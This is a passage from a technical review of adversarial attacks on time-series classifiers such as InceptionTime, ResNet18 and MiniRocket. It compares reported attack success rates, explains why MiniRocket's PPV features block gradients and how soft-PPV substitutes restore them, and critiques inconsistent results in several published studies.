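On FordA, the engine-noise dataset, Ismail Fawaz and colleagues also varied ε. BIM brought accuracy almost to zero as ε grew, but FGSM stopped working well at larger values. They attribute this to FGSM adding the full ε at every point, whether or not that helps change the label. Suppose the wrong label applies only between 0.05 and 0.3 along the direction of the gradient's sign. A step of 0.1 lands in that region and a step of 0.5 overshoots it, whereas BIM can recompute its direction and turn back. A larger budget includes every perturbation that a smaller one allows, so the best possible attack can't get worse as ε grows. A rise in measured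 accuracy with ε therefore reflects a weaker attack rather than a more robust classifier.

### InceptionTime and SWAP

In 2023, Dong and colleagues tested SWAP, their attack that aims for the runner-up class, against InceptionTime on all 128 datasets of the 2018 archive. They compared it with GM, the earlier attack that aims for a random wrong class, and SGM, a smoothed version of GM. The distances are averages over successful attacks only.

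| Attack | Success rate | Mean L2 distance |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 45.2% | 1.98 |
| BIM | 43.5% | 1.13 |
| GM | 44.5% | 1.25 |
| GM with size penalty | 37.4% | 0.63 |
| SGM | 32.4% | 0.57 |
| SWAP | 53.4% | 0.77 |
| SWAP with size penalty | 52.3% | 0.54 |

SWAP's success rate was 8.2 percentage points higher than FGSM's, which is the 18% relative improvement reported in the abstract. The size penalty made SWAP's perturbations 30% smaller and lowered its success rate by only 1.1 points.

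Oddly, BIM did slightly worse than a single step of FGSM, even though it took 1,000 steps of 0.0005, enough to cross the whole budget several times. On the 2019 ResNet, BIM had been clearly better. Saturation could explain the result, since SWAP's loss avoids saturation, but this is a guess because Dong and colleagues didn't report how often the gradient was zero.

### Five networks on 128 datasets

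Dong also took part in a broader comparison the following year, *Correlation Analysis of Adversarial Attack in Time Series Classification*, by Li and colleagues. It covers an Inception network and four others. LSTM-FCN runs a recurrent network beside an FCN, and MACNN combines convolutions of several lengths with an attention mechanism. ResNet18 is an 18-layer residual network from image recognition. TS2V is the self-supervised encoder TS2Vec, whose robustness is in dispute. Each cell gives the success rate, with the mean L2 distance of successful attacks in brackets:

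| Network | PGD | SWAP | SWAP, size penalty | SWAP, low-frequency penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception | 64.8% (1.33) | 73.6% (1.06) | 73.5% (0.94) | 73.8% (0.74) |
| LSTM-FCN | 63.9% (1.37) | 72.6% (1.15) | 72.3% (0.98) | 72.9% (0.65) |
| MACNN | 51.3% (0.70) | 58.0% (0.83) | 40.2% (0.26) | 59.4% (0.49) |
| ResNet18 | 86.9% (0.66) | 90.7% (0.50) | 90.6% (0.43) | 90.8% (0.32) |
| TS2V | 50.8% (1.28) | 65.1% (1.36) | 44.1% (0.54) | 65.3% (0.86) |

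The column headed PGD appears to report GM rather than the standard PGD attack of Mądry and colleagues. Li and colleagues write that the attack picks its target class at random, and their charts label it "PGD (GM)". It therefore does worse than SWAP mostly because of how its target is chosen, and the gap is weak evidence of how SWAP would compare with ordinary PGD.

ResNet18 looks by far the easiest to fool. Attacks on it succeeded most often and changed the series less than attacks on Inception did. MACNN is harder to rank, because attacks on it often failed but changed the series little when they succeeded. Vanishing gradients on some series would produce this pattern. They would also explain why penalizing the size of the change cut the success rate by 18 points on MACNN but only 0.1 on ResNet18, since even a mild penalty can outweigh a very small gradient.

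SWAP's success rate against Inception rose from 53.4% in a 2023 study to 73.6% in a 2024 study that used the same 128 datasets and a tenth as many steps. The later study used a new implementation in a different software library. It also counted every misclassified series as a success, including any that the model got wrong before the attack, which may explain part of the increase. The 20-point difference between the studies is about as large as the gap between Inception and ResNet18.

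A later experiment did not reproduce that gap. Han (2025), in *Lightweight Defense Against Adversarial Attacks in Time Series Classification*, attacked InceptionTime on all 128 datasets and ResNet18 on two datasets from each category of the archive, with changes of up to 0.1. If one counts every misclassified series, as Li's group did, the results are:

| Attack | InceptionTime | ResNet18 |
|---|---|---|
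| None | 17.7% | 19.3% |
| FGSM | 51.4% | 50.0% |
| BIM | 54.7% | 50.8% |
| PGD | 56.3% | 50.5% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 55.4% | 51.1% |
| SWAP | 53.7% | 40.8% |

Here ResNet18 is slightly harder to fool than InceptionTime, and SWAP is the weakest attack on it. Han used fewer datasets for ResNet18, but that is unlikely to explain a fall from about 90% to about 50%. Only one study therefore supports the claim that ResNet18 is unusually vulnerable. In both experiments, attacks with small changes make these networks misclassify at least half of the test series.

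### Do the networks rely on fine detail?

Li and colleagues think the networks fail because they rely on local, high-frequency detail, such as a zigzag from one measurement to the next, and neglect the low-frequency overall shape of a series, such as a heartbeat's general rise and fall. If so, an attacker should get more effect from adding a zigzag than from adding a slow drift of the same size.

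The idea came from a preliminary experiment with InceptionTime on the 128 datasets. The researchers added a penalty to the attack based on the correlation between the original series and a time-shifted copy of the altered one. A weighting function with an adjustable midpoint determined which shifts counted most. For each dataset, they tried ten midpoints and divided each success rate by the highest of the ten. Relative success tended to fall as the midpoint moved towards longer shifts, which they took as a sign that the model relies on local information.

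That inference is shaky. At any shift, the correlation between x and x + r is the correlation of x with itself, which the attacker can't change, plus the correlation of x with r. The penalty therefore pushes r in a direction that depends on x and the midpoint. Some of these directions evidently interfere with the attack more than others, but that could happen whether or not the network relies on short stretches of the series.

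The low-frequency penalty gives better evidence. Compared with plain SWAP, it shortened the mean distance by 30% to 44% across the five networks, and success rose slightly on all of them, so low-frequency changes seem to have contributed little to the attack. But the penalty also discourages large perturbations of any kind, and in the 2023 experiment an ordinary size penalty had already shortened SWAP's distance by 30% while lowering success by about one percentage point. The advantage of targeting low frequencies may therefore be small on Inception. An experiment could isolate it by tuning both penalties to produce the same distance and comparing success, or by penalising high frequencies equally strongly and checking whether the attack becomes less effective.

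Li and colleagues tried another penalty, meant to raise the perturbation's frequency by keeping the altered series at a small angle to the original. It made almost no difference. On Inception, the attack had a 73.6% success rate and a distance of 1.06, the same as plain SWAP. They suspect poor settings. A more basic problem is that the angle depends on the perturbation's size and its alignment with the series, and doesn't inherently depend on whether its frequency is high. The failure is therefore not evidence against their theory either.

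Their defence experiments allow a stricter test by adding a smoothing layer in front of each network to remove fine detail from the input. If high-frequency perturbations work because networks use fine detail, smoothing should remove much of their advantage. The table shows how much the low-frequency penalty shortened SWAP's distance in each case.

| Network | No smoothing | With smoothing |
|---|---|---|
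| Inception | 30% | 34% |
| LSTM-FCN | 44% | 40% |
| MACNN | 41% | 34% |
| ResNet18 | 36% | 16% |
| TS2V | 37% | 41% |

Only ResNet18 clearly behaved as the theory predicts. On Inception and TS2V, the advantage even grew. Smoothing may have left enough of the relevant frequencies intact. The paper doesn't rule this out, because it doesn't compare the band that the smoothing layer removes with the band that the penalty discourages.

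Removing low frequencies from the perturbation gives a similar result. *Towards Imperceptible Adversarial Attacks for Time Series Classification with Local Perturbations* (Gu, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) decomposes the perturbation into cosine waves and deletes the lowest-frequency quarter. Against InceptionTime on a two-class ECG dataset, the attack succeeded 82.5% of the time without this filter and 82.6% with it, while the L2 distance fell from 14.67 to 13.25.

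The unchanged success rate supports Li's group, but the distances are hard to trust. The method rescales the filtered perturbation to restore its L2 size, so filtering shouldn't shrink it. The distances are also too large for the stated budget of 0.25 per point, because the longest series in the archive's two-class ECG datasets have 136 points, and moving each by 0.25 gives an L2 distance of only 2.9.

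The input gradient would be a more direct test. A small perturbation r changes the loss by about Σₜ gₜrₜ, where g is the gradient, and a Fourier transform splits this sum into contributions from each frequency. If a network is most sensitive to fine detail, most of the gradient's energy, |Gₖ|², will lie at high frequencies k, where G is the Fourier transform of g. Computing this takes one backward pass per series and no penalty tuning. The existing results make it likely that attacks can succeed without much of the low-frequency part of a perturbation, but they don't establish that reliance on fine detail is the main reason the networks fail.

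### What could make one architecture easier to fool?

Global average pooling may make a network easier to fool because it lets small changes at many time steps add up. It can't explain the difference that Li's group found between InceptionTime and ResNet18, since both use it. Gu and colleagues attacked InceptionTime and a TCN with PGD at ε = 0.25. The success rates against InceptionTime and the TCN, respectively, were 84.1% and 84.6% on the ECG data, 76.2% and 70.3% on UWave, and 87.1% and 85.0% on Phoneme. If their TCN takes its label from the last time step, as many do, then using that step instead of an average made little difference to the success rate.

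**Filter length.** Short filters cover only a few points at a time, which might make a network more sensitive to fine detail. But the most damaging frequency depends on the filter's weights as well as its length. With the filter [−1, 0, 1], a zigzag of +ε, −ε, +ε has no effect on the output, because the two end points are equal and cancel. A slower wave of +ε, +ε, −ε, −ε changes the output by up to 2ε. The studies above don't isolate the effect of filter length, because they compare finished designs that differ in many other ways. An experiment could do so by training the same network with filters of several lengths and attacking each version.

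An ensemble that averages several networks should be somewhat harder to attack if its members have different weaknesses. For simplicity, suppose it averages their logits. To first order, an L-infinity attacker can reduce the correct class's lead by at most ε times the sum of the absolute values of the lead's gradient. If two members have gradients of (0.3, −0.2) and (0.3, 0.2), the attacker can reduce the lead by 0.5ε in either one alone. Their average has a gradient of (0.3, 0), so the attacker can reduce the ensemble's lead by only 0.3ε. If both members had the same gradient, averaging would give no protection.

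Han tested an ensemble of six networks. Five each applied a different random alteration to the input, such as added noise, and the sixth applied none. Accuracy under PGD rose from 43.7% to 55.9% for InceptionTime and from 49.5% to 66.8% for ResNet18. The random alterations also make the gradients noisy, so it is hard to tell how much of the gain came from averaging the networks. A single InceptionTime with a randomly chosen alteration reached 54.3% under PGD, almost as much as the ensemble, although its accuracy without an attack fell to 62.1%. For ResNet18, the single randomised network reached only 48.1%, so averaging probably helped there. An attack that averages the gradient over many random draws would be a fairer test of both.

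Overfitting to a small training set could make a network easier or harder to attack. A network that has memorised a few dozen series may place its class boundaries very close to new series, so that small changes push them across. It may also become so confident that its gradients vanish, which makes a weak attack fail. Ismail Fawaz and colleagues attribute their ResNet's 30% accuracy on DiatomSizeReduction to overfitting, but they didn't measure how attack success depends on the number of training series.

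Chance in training also affects accuracy. Tariq and colleagues report accuracy without an attack of 56% ± 15 points on OliveOil, which has 30 training series, and 70% ± 26 points on ProximalPhalanxOutlineCorrect, despite its much larger training set. Such variation largely averages out over 128 datasets, but comparing two architectures on a single dataset requires several training runs of each.

### Transformers, state-space models and pretrained models

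Researchers have since attacked newer architectures, though on far fewer datasets. The results in *GENADA*, averaged over its three datasets, allow a comparison of the recurrent LSTM, the convolutional ResCNN and the transformer PatchTST, which cuts a series into short patches and relates them to one another. The share of changed labels was:

| Network | FGSM | Iterated FGSM | Best attack on each dataset |
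|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 57.3% | 60.2% | 78.9% |
| PatchTST | 62.9% | 84.5% | 86.5% |
| ResCNN | 22.4% | 94.8% | 95.0% |

The convolutional network looks by far the hardest to fool with one gradient step, but with ten steps it is the easiest on all three datasets. PatchTST is easier to fool than the LSTM with either attack.

The LSTM's lower figures fit the results of Ding and colleagues, whose PGD attack also succeeded less often on a recurrent network than on a convolutional one. Gradients often fade as they pass back through many recurrent steps, so the attacks on recurrent networks may have been weak. But Kocal and colleagues cite earlier work that found recurrent networks highly susceptible. For each new dataset, their system chooses a resilient network from 14 designs, using results on the most similar known dataset. Choosing this way would be unnecessary if one design were always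 the most robust.

State-space models process a series by updating a hidden state at every step, in the simplest case with a linear rule. They have become realistic targets, since *MambaSL* (2026) reports state-of-the-art classification accuracy from a single state-space layer. In *Concealed Adversarial attacks on neural networks for sequential data*, Sokerin, Anikin and colleagues (2025) attacked the state-space model S4, ResCNN, PatchTST and a recurrent network with attention on six UCR datasets. They measured an attack's effect as 1 minus the F1 score, which combines the share of a class's series that a model identifies with the share of its predictions of that class that are correct. Plain iterated FGSM averaged 0.861 over the 24 combinations of network and dataset.

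The paper's results for individual networks combine this effect with how well the attack avoids detection, so they can't be used to rank the networks by vulnerability. The attack's average score of 0.861 across the four networks still limits how well any one of them could have resisted it. Even if the attack had scored a perfect 1 on three networks, it would have needed 4 × 0.861 − 3 = 0.444 on the fourth. S4's average F1 score under attack was therefore at most 0.556, although every network had scored above 0.75 on every dataset before the attack.

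However, the perturbations could be large. Sokerin and colleagues usually used at least 40 steps of 0.005 to 0.05 each, and their formula for this attack has no projection to limit the total change. Over 40 steps, a point could therefore move by 0.2 at the smallest step size and by 2 at the largest. These results show that a state-space classifier can fail under attack, but not that it fails as easily as a convolutional network does at ε = 0.1.

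The dataset can matter as much as the network. In *Exposing Vulnerabilities in Explanation for Time Series Classifiers via Dual-Target Attacks*, PGD succeeded on about 95% of ECG series but on about 85%, 75% and 50% in three simulated datasets. This matches the 2019 finding that simulated data are often harder to attack, although success rates varied widely among the three.

The available measurements of attacks on large pretrained models come mainly from forecasting, where an attack succeeds by increasing the error rather than changing a label. *Keep the Lights On, Keep the Lengths in Check* (2025) attacked the pretrained forecaster TimesFM with a perturbation scale of 0.2 and found that PGD had a larger effect than FGSM, as it usually does on convolutional classifiers. *Are Time-Series Foundation Models Deployment-Ready?* and *Adversarial Robustness of Deep State Space Models for Forecasting*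 (2026) also study forecasters. Forecasting errors can't be converted into rates of changed labels, so comparing a pretrained model with InceptionTime would require adding a classification layer to the pretrained model and attacking both on the same UCR datasets.

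## Can gradients be used against classifiers built on random kernels?

An attacker can use gradients against a random-kernel classifier, but usually has to replace part of the model to make them useful. The two best-known designs, ROCKET and MiniRocket, count how often a convolution's output exceeds a threshold, and the derivative of that count is zero almost everywhere. Published results on the robustness of these classifiers conflict, probably because the experiments handled the zero derivative differently.

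### How ROCKET and MiniRocket work

*ROCKET* (Dempster, Petitjean and Webb, 2019) showed that a convolutional classifier can be accurate without learning its kernels. ROCKET generates 10,000 kernels at random and never changes them. Each kernel has 7, 9 or 11 weights, drawn from a normal distribution and then shifted so that they sum to zero. It also has a random bias between −1 and 1 and a random dilation, which can stretch it over the whole series. ROCKET slides each kernel along the series and keeps the maximum of the output and the proportion of its values that are positive (PPV). This gives 20,000 features per series, and training only fits a linear classifier to them.

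On the UCR datasets, the classifier uses ridge regression, which fits linear scores to the classes while penalising large weights, and it predicts the class with the highest score. Because these scores are not probabilities, the margin loss is the natural choice for an attacker.

ROCKET took 1 hour 50 minutes to train and test on 85 datasets using a single processor core, while InceptionTime took more than six days using graphics processors. Their accuracy did not differ by a statistically significant amount. Using the proportion of positive values (PPV) in each kernel's output as a feature affected ROCKET's accuracy more than any other design choice the researchers tested. Including the maximum as a second feature improved accuracy slightly, but the improvement was not statistically significant.

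*MINIROCKET* (Dempster, Schmidt and Webb, 2021) then removed almost all the randomness. Each MiniRocket kernel has nine weights, six of −1 and three of 2, and MiniRocket uses all 84 possible arrangements. It drops the maximum and keeps only PPV. To set the thresholds for each combination of kernel and dilation, it picks a training series at random, computes the convolution and takes quantiles of the output. Each kernel has 119 combinations of dilation and threshold, which makes 84 × 119 = 9,996 features (*HDC-MiniROCKET*, 2022). MiniRocket is up to 75 times faster than ROCKET on larger datasets and about as accurate.

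The random choices stay fixed after training, so a white-box attacker can see all of them. Even an attacker without access to the trained MiniRocket model lacks only the thresholds and the weights of the linear classifier, because the 84 kernels are public and the dilations follow from the length of the series.

### Why PPV blocks the gradient

For a kernel with n outputs z₁ to zₙ and a threshold b,

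PPV = (1/n)·Σᵢ 1[zᵢ > b]

where the bracket counts as 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Suppose the threshold is 0 and a kernel produces the outputs (0.3, −0.2, 0.05, −0.6, 0.1). Three of the five are positive, so PPV is 0.6. If the third output falls from 0.05 to 0.01, PPV is still 0.6. If it falls to −0.01, PPV drops to 0.4. The derivative is therefore zero everywhere except at the crossing itself, where it doesn't exist.

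Backpropagation multiplies by this zero, so MiniRocket's input gradient is zero for practically every series. FGSM and BIM therefore achieve nothing, as with a fully saturated loss, and here a random start doesn't give PGD a gradient either. Some software stops with an error instead of returning zeros, which alerts the experimenter to the problem.

The problem is harder to notice with ROCKET because its maximum features do have a derivative. If zᵢ is a kernel's largest output, a small increase in the point under weight wⱼ changes the maximum by wⱼ times that increase. ROCKET's exact gradient is therefore not zero, but it passes only through the maxima, each of which depends on at most 11 points of the series. It leaves out the PPV features, which matter most for accuracy. An attack that follows this gradient runs without errors but may still be very weak.

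A zero derivative only describes infinitely small changes, but the attacker can make larger ones. Each point of the series enters up to nine outputs per feature, or about 90,000 comparisons across MiniRocket's 9,996 features. If the series is z-normalised and resembles white noise, raising one point by 0.1 changes the result of roughly 800 of those comparisons. Each changed comparison moves one PPV by 1/n. The classifier's score therefore changes in very small, closely spaced steps, which over a distance of 0.1 behave much like a slope.

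An attacker can estimate that slope without derivatives by changing one time step at a time, as BlackTreeS does. For MiniRocket, a tiny change would usually give an estimate of zero, but a change nearly as large as the perturbation budget would measure the average slope. Each gradient takes about one query per time step, so the method is slow on long series.

### How far can a budget move the features?

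With dilation d, a perturbation r changes the output at position i by

Δzᵢ = Σⱼ wⱼ·rᵢ₊ⱼ·d

where j runs over the nine weights. The change is largest when the attacker raises the points under the three 2s by ε and lowers those under the six −1s by ε. It then equals ε·(6 × 1 + 3 × 2) = 12ε, which is 1.2 for ε = 0.1. For a ROCKET kernel with nine weights the average is about 6.8ε, or 0.68.

How much a shift of 1.2 matters depends on the series and the dilation. Take a z-normalised series of one full sine wave over 286 points, the length of a Coffee spectrum, and the kernel (−1, −1, −1, −1, −1, −1, 2, 2, 2). With a dilation of 1, neighbouring points are nearly equal and the outputs range only from about −0.84 to 0.84, so the attacker can turn any one of them from positive to negative. With a dilation of 10, the outputs reach about 7.7, and the same budget can flip only those fairly close to the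 threshold. Features with small dilations, which respond to fine detail, should therefore be the easiest to manipulate on a smooth series, and MiniRocket computes more of these than features with large dilations.

Adding the same constant to every point doesn't help the attacker over most of the series, because the kernel's weights sum to zero and its output stays the same. Outputs near the edges can change, because half of MiniRocket's combinations of kernel and dilation pad the series with zeros, and the constant isn't added to the padding. When the kernel above is centred on the first point, its first four weights fall on the padding. The other five are −1, −1, 2, 2 and 2, which sum to 4, so adding 0.1 to every point raises the output by 0.4.

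Because the weights sum to zero, a perturbation away from the edges also can't raise a kernel's average output. Lowering a single point by 0.1 raises six outputs by 0.1 and lowers three by 0.2. But PPV counts the outputs above the threshold, regardless of how far above it they are. If all nine outputs were less than 0.1 below the threshold, six would cross it and PPV would rise by 6/n. An attacker can thus raise PPV by raising outputs that are just below the threshold while lowering outputs that are far from it.

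It is harder to find one perturbation that works across thousands of features. Neighbouring outputs are computed from some of the same points, and a change that helps the attack through one feature may hinder it through another, so the limit of 1.2 for a single output doesn't determine how far the final score can move.

It does allow a crude proof of robustness, though. An output can cross its threshold only if it is within 12ε of that threshold. For example, if a MiniRocket kernel produced the five outputs above and ε is 0.01, only 0.05 and 0.1 are within 0.12 of zero, so PPV could fall from 0.6 to as low as 0.2 but could not rise. One can compute the most harmful change to every feature in this way, multiply each change by the feature's weight in the linear classifier and add up the results. If the true class leads by more than this total, no perturbation within the budget can change the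 label. The calculation is pessimistic because it treats every output as free to move independently. At ε = 0.1 it would allow all five outputs to cross, so it would probably prove robustness only at small budgets.

### A sigmoid in place of the step

The most direct way to obtain a useful gradient is to replace the hard step with a smooth one. *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024) gives the standard form, a sigmoid with a scale parameter. Applied to PPV, with the scale written as a temperature τ, it becomes

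soft PPV = (1/n)·Σᵢ 1/(1 + exp(−(zᵢ − b)/τ))

An output far above the threshold counts as almost 1, one far below as almost 0, and one exactly at the threshold as 0.5. With τ = 0.1, the five outputs count as 0.953, 0.119, 0.622, 0.002 and 0.731, so soft PPV is 0.486, compared with a true PPV of 0.6. If output i counts as sᵢ, the derivative of soft PPV with respect to that output is sᵢ·(1 − sᵢ)/(n·τ). The table shows these derivatives at three temperatures.

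| Temperature | Soft PPV | Output 0.3 | Output −0.2 | Output 0.05 | Output −0.6 | Output 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.483 | 0.049 | 0.050 | 0.050 | 0.046 | 0.050 |
| 0.1 | 0.486 | 0.090 | 0.210 | 0.470 | 0.005 | 0.393 |
| 0.01 | 0.599 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.133 | 0.000 | 0.001 |

At τ = 0.1, the derivative is largest for the outputs closest to the threshold, which are the ones a small perturbation can push across it. At τ = 0.01, soft PPV almost equals the true PPV, but nearly all the derivatives have vanished again.

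A high temperature makes the step too smooth, and the attacker loses the gradient, as happens when the step is too sharp. At τ = 1, all five outputs have almost the same derivative. A point away from the edges enters nine outputs, once with each weight of the kernel. If those nine outputs have equal derivatives, the point's gradient is proportional to the sum of the weights, which is zero. The spread of the outputs varies with the series and the dilation, so it makes sense to run the attack at several temperatures and keep any perturbation that fools the real classifier.

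*Predicting Surface Texture in Steel Manufacturing at Speed* (Milne and Xie, 2023) introduced soft PPV into ROCKET to predict the roughness of galvanised steel from laser reflections quickly enough for a moving production line. Milne and Xie point out that soft PPV would let gradients flow through the model, but they didn't use them. On their data, the model predicted as well with soft PPV as with hard PPV, as long as the step wasn't too soft.

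Their formula is not quite right for an attack, because it adds a constant inside the sigmoid:

1/(1 + exp(−λx − 3))

Here λ plays the role of 1/τ. Milne and Xie explain that the constant should keep negative outputs from contributing much, but the printed sign does the opposite, and an output of 0 counts as 0.95. With λ = 10, the formula gives the five example outputs a soft PPV of 0.746, or 0.140 if the sign is reversed to match the explanation. Either version can work for prediction, since the linear model trains on the soft features and can adapt to them. An attacker facing a finished classifier with hard thresholds should leave the constant out, because at λ = 10 it moves the steepest part of the sigmoid 0.3 away from the real threshold and the attack concentrates on the wrong outputs.

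The choice of software matters for the same reason. In *FluffyRocket*, a version of MiniRocket that includes soft PPV, JSS95 notes that tsai's *MINIROCKET Pytorch* lacks it. The tsai version, part of a library of time-series models, still looks ready for a gradient attack because it can compute MiniRocket's features inside a neural network.

### A substitute gradient in the backward pass only

An attack on the softened model targets a slightly different classifier. Suppose a classifier uses only the PPV of the five example outputs and assigns class A when it exceeds 0.5. The true PPV is 0.6, so the label is A. The soft PPV is 0.486, so the softened model already gives the wrong label, and an attack that stops at the first wrong label would stop before changing the input.

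*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) introduces a method that avoids this, called backward pass differentiable approximation. The attacker runs the real model, with its hard steps, in the forward pass and uses the smooth approximation only to compute the gradient in the backward pass. In the example, the forward pass gives a PPV of 0.6, so the attack continues. By the sigmoid's derivatives, lowering the outputs lowers PPV. If the attacker can lower every output by 0.06, they become (0.24, −0.26, −0.01, −0.66, 0.04), the true PPV falls to 0.4, and the label changes.

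The method often needs more steps than an ordinary attack because each step is only approximately right. Athalye and colleagues still found the method necessary against some image defences. When they used the approximation in both the forward and backward passes, the attack failed completely against one defence and was many times less effective against another.

The difference should be smaller for ROCKET and MiniRocket. In those image defences, a deep network followed the layer that the attackers approximated, so a wrong value in the forward pass could change every later derivative. A random-kernel classifier has only a linear model after PPV, and the derivative of a linear score doesn't depend on the feature values. With two classes and sign-based steps, both versions of the attack therefore move in the same direction, provided the softened model's loss doesn't saturate. The attacker can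 still use the real forward pass to check when the label has changed and which perturbation is the best so far. With more than two classes, the attacker can also use it to find the highest-scoring wrong class.

The substitute gradient is easy to add to PGD or AutoPGD and requires no training. But it requires access to the thresholds and linear weights, so the method is fully white-box.

### Attacking an imitation

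An attacker can avoid the counting step by using a surrogate model. The student-network method that Karim and colleagues used in 2019 against a DTW nearest-neighbour classifier would also work for MiniRocket.

Their student was a small convolutional network trained on half of each dataset's test set. In the black-box version, it learned only from the target's predicted labels. In the white-box version, it learned equally from the true labels and the target's probabilities. A nearest-neighbour classifier doesn't output probabilities, so they computed them by applying softmax to the negative distance between the series and the closest training series in each class. With distances of 2 and 3, for example, the two classes get probabilities of 0.73 and 0.27. A similar conversion would work for the scores of a ridge classifier.

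The attacks found adversarial examples, but attacking through a student is less effective than attacking the classifier directly. Karim and colleagues also attacked an FCN, once directly and once through a student trained only on the FCN's predicted labels. Over 42 datasets, the direct attack found significantly more adversarial examples (p = 6 × 10⁻⁷). On Trace, with the second class as the target, the direct attack found 37 and the attack through the student found one. Part of that gap may come from training the student on labels alone. But on the DTW classifier, access to probabilities made no significant difference (p = 0.19), so a large part of the gap is probably due to the student imitating the classifier imperfectly.

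A successful attack through a student shows that the target is vulnerable, but a failed one may only mean that the student was a poor copy. A white-box attacker on MiniRocket has little reason to use a student, since soft PPV gives a surrogate with the target's own kernels, thresholds and linear weights.

### The claim that fixed kernels resist attack

*Investigating strategies towards adversarially robust time series classification* (*Pattern Recognition Letters*, 2022) reports that classifiers using fixed kernels are robust against adversarial attacks. Its highlights describe this as "empirically proven" on 85 datasets for two state-of-the-art attacks. The paper makes the same claim for classifiers based on Euclidean distance.

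"Proven" is too strong for an experiment with two attacks, which can only show that those two failed. How much their failure means depends on how they obtained a gradient, which the paper's abstract and highlights don't specify. If the attacks used the exact gradient, they had only the maxima to work with, or nothing at all, so the classifiers would have stayed accurate however fragile they were. If the perturbations came from another network, the experiment measured how well they transferred to these classifiers. Only attacks using soft PPV or a comparable substitute would have tested the worst case.

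Transfer seems the most likely of the three. Ismail Fawaz and colleagues had applied two attacks, FGSM and BIM, to a ResNet on 85 datasets, and the resulting series would have been easy to try on other classifiers. This is a guess based on the matching numbers. If it is right, the finding is still useful to someone worried about an attacker who has only a similar network, but it doesn't cover an attacker who has the random-kernel model itself.

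The claim about Euclidean distance has a firmer basis, because a Euclidean nearest-neighbour classifier provably assigns the same label if the perturbation is small enough compared with the gaps between series. Fixed kernels have no such general guarantee. Their weights can't adapt to fine detail in a small training set, which might make them somewhat harder to attack, but the linear classifier on top is still trained on thousands of features, many of which respond to fine detail.

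### Success rates on MiniRocket

Gu and colleagues found the opposite in 2025. They tested MiniRocket as well as the TCN and InceptionTime, with the same ε of 0.25 and ten steps for the iterative attacks. The table gives the success rates of FGSM, PGD and their own attack, SFAttack, which concentrates the perturbation in one stretch of the series.

| Dataset | Attack | TCN | InceptionTime | MiniRocket |
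|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECG | FGSM | 76.2% | 78.3% | 77.5% |
| ECG | PGD | 84.6% | 84.1% | 80.4% |
| ECG | SFAttack | 83.5% | 82.6% | 84.6% |
| UWave | FGSM | 71.5% | 72.5% | 72.4% |
| UWave | PGD | 70.3% | 76.2% | 72.6% |
| UWave | SFAttack | 75.6% | 75.4% | 74.9% |
| Phoneme | FGSM | 82.2% | 84.6% | 82.4% |
| Phoneme | PGD | 85.0% | 87.1% | 91.5% |
| Phoneme | SFAttack | 90.1% | 89.5% | 91.7% |

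Averaged over the three datasets, PGD succeeded on 80.0% of series for the TCN, 82.5% for InceptionTime and 81.5% for MiniRocket. By these figures, random-kernel features give no protection at all. (The paper's text credits SFAttack with an average of 83.7%, but that is its average on MiniRocket alone. Over all three classifiers it is 83.1%.)

Gu and colleagues call these white-box attacks but don't explain where MiniRocket's gradients came from. The exact gradient is zero, so FGSM using it would have left every series unchanged, and its success rate on ECG would have equalled MiniRocket's ordinary error rate, which should be below 10%. The reported rate is 77.5%, so they must have used some substitute, either a surrogate or a different model.

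The paper may have attacked MultiRocket rather than MiniRocket. Its list of targets cites the MultiRocket publication as the source for MiniRocket, although it cites the correct one elsewhere and this may be a simple slip. *MultiRocket* (2021) describes a larger, related model that computes four features from each convolution output: PPV, the mean of the positive values, the mean of their positions and the length of the longest positive stretch. The mean of the positive values has an ordinary derivative, because raising a positive output raises the mean. A gradient attack on MultiRocket would therefore run without any substitute, and its success would be weak evidence about a classifier that uses PPV alone.

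### How much of the success was there before the attack?

Gu and colleagues count an attack as successful whenever the label after it differs from the true one. A series that the classifier already got wrong therefore also counts, unless the attack happens to correct it. This matters most on Phoneme, a difficult set of speech sounds. In Dempster and colleagues' results for the original archive, ROCKET labels only 28.0% of the Phoneme test series correctly and InceptionTime 33.5%.

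One can estimate the attack's effect by subtracting the classifier's ordinary error rate from the reported success rate and dividing by its ordinary accuracy. The next table does this for PGD, assuming that the attack corrected none of the classifier's errors. It uses ROCKET's published accuracy in place of MiniRocket's, since the two are about equally accurate. "ECG" and "UWave" could each refer to several datasets in the archive, so their figures are ranges.

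| Dataset and classifier | Reported success | Errors without an attack | Correct labels that the attack changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECG, InceptionTime | 84% | 0–9% | 83–84% |
| ECG, MiniRocket | 80% | 0–9% | 78–80% |
| UWave, InceptionTime | 76% | 5–23% | 69–75% |
| UWave, MiniRocket | 73% | 2–23% | 64–72% |
| Phoneme, InceptionTime | 87% | 66% | 62% |
| Phoneme, MiniRocket | 91% | 72% | 69% |

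After the correction, Phoneme changes from the dataset where InceptionTime looks easiest to fool to the one where it looks hardest. Nearly four-fifths of the reported attack success on MiniRocket would have occurred without any attack. MiniRocket still doesn't look robust, though, because PGD changed about two-thirds or more of its correct predictions on every dataset.

### The perturbations are too large for the budget

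A more serious problem is that many of the L2 perturbation sizes reported for MiniRocket exceed the limit of ε√T, as with InceptionTime on the ECG data. The table uses the longest series in the archive that each name could refer to, and includes the norm of a z-normalised series for scale.

| Dataset | Points | Largest L2 distance at ε = 0.25 | Norm of the series | Reported L2 distances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
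| ECG | 136 | 2.9 | 11.7 | 14.2–19.4 |
| UWave | 945 | 7.7 | 30.7 | 15.3–24.1 |
| Phoneme | 1,024 | 8.0 | 32.0 | 4.6–6.3 |

On ECG, the smallest distance for any of the three classifiers is 10.34, which would require a series of at least 1,711 points. The distances on Phoneme are below the limit, but they are also inconsistent with ε. FGSM moves every point with a non-zero gradient by the full ε, so the distance on a network like InceptionTime should be almost exactly 8.0, but the reported figure is 5.31. Reading ε as an L2 budget makes the discrepancy larger, since no distance could then exceed 0.25.

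Either the budget or the distances must therefore be wrong. If the distances are right and the ECG series were z-normalised, the perturbations were larger than the series. PGD's average distance on MiniRocket was 17.3, while two unrelated z-normalised series of 136 points are about 16.5 apart. A perturbation of that size could replace a heartbeat with a completely different recording, and any accurate classifier should then change its label. If ε = 0.25 is right and only the distances are wrong, the attacks stayed within a fairly small budget and MiniRocket is about as easy to fool as InceptionTime.

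## Would anyone notice the change in the series?

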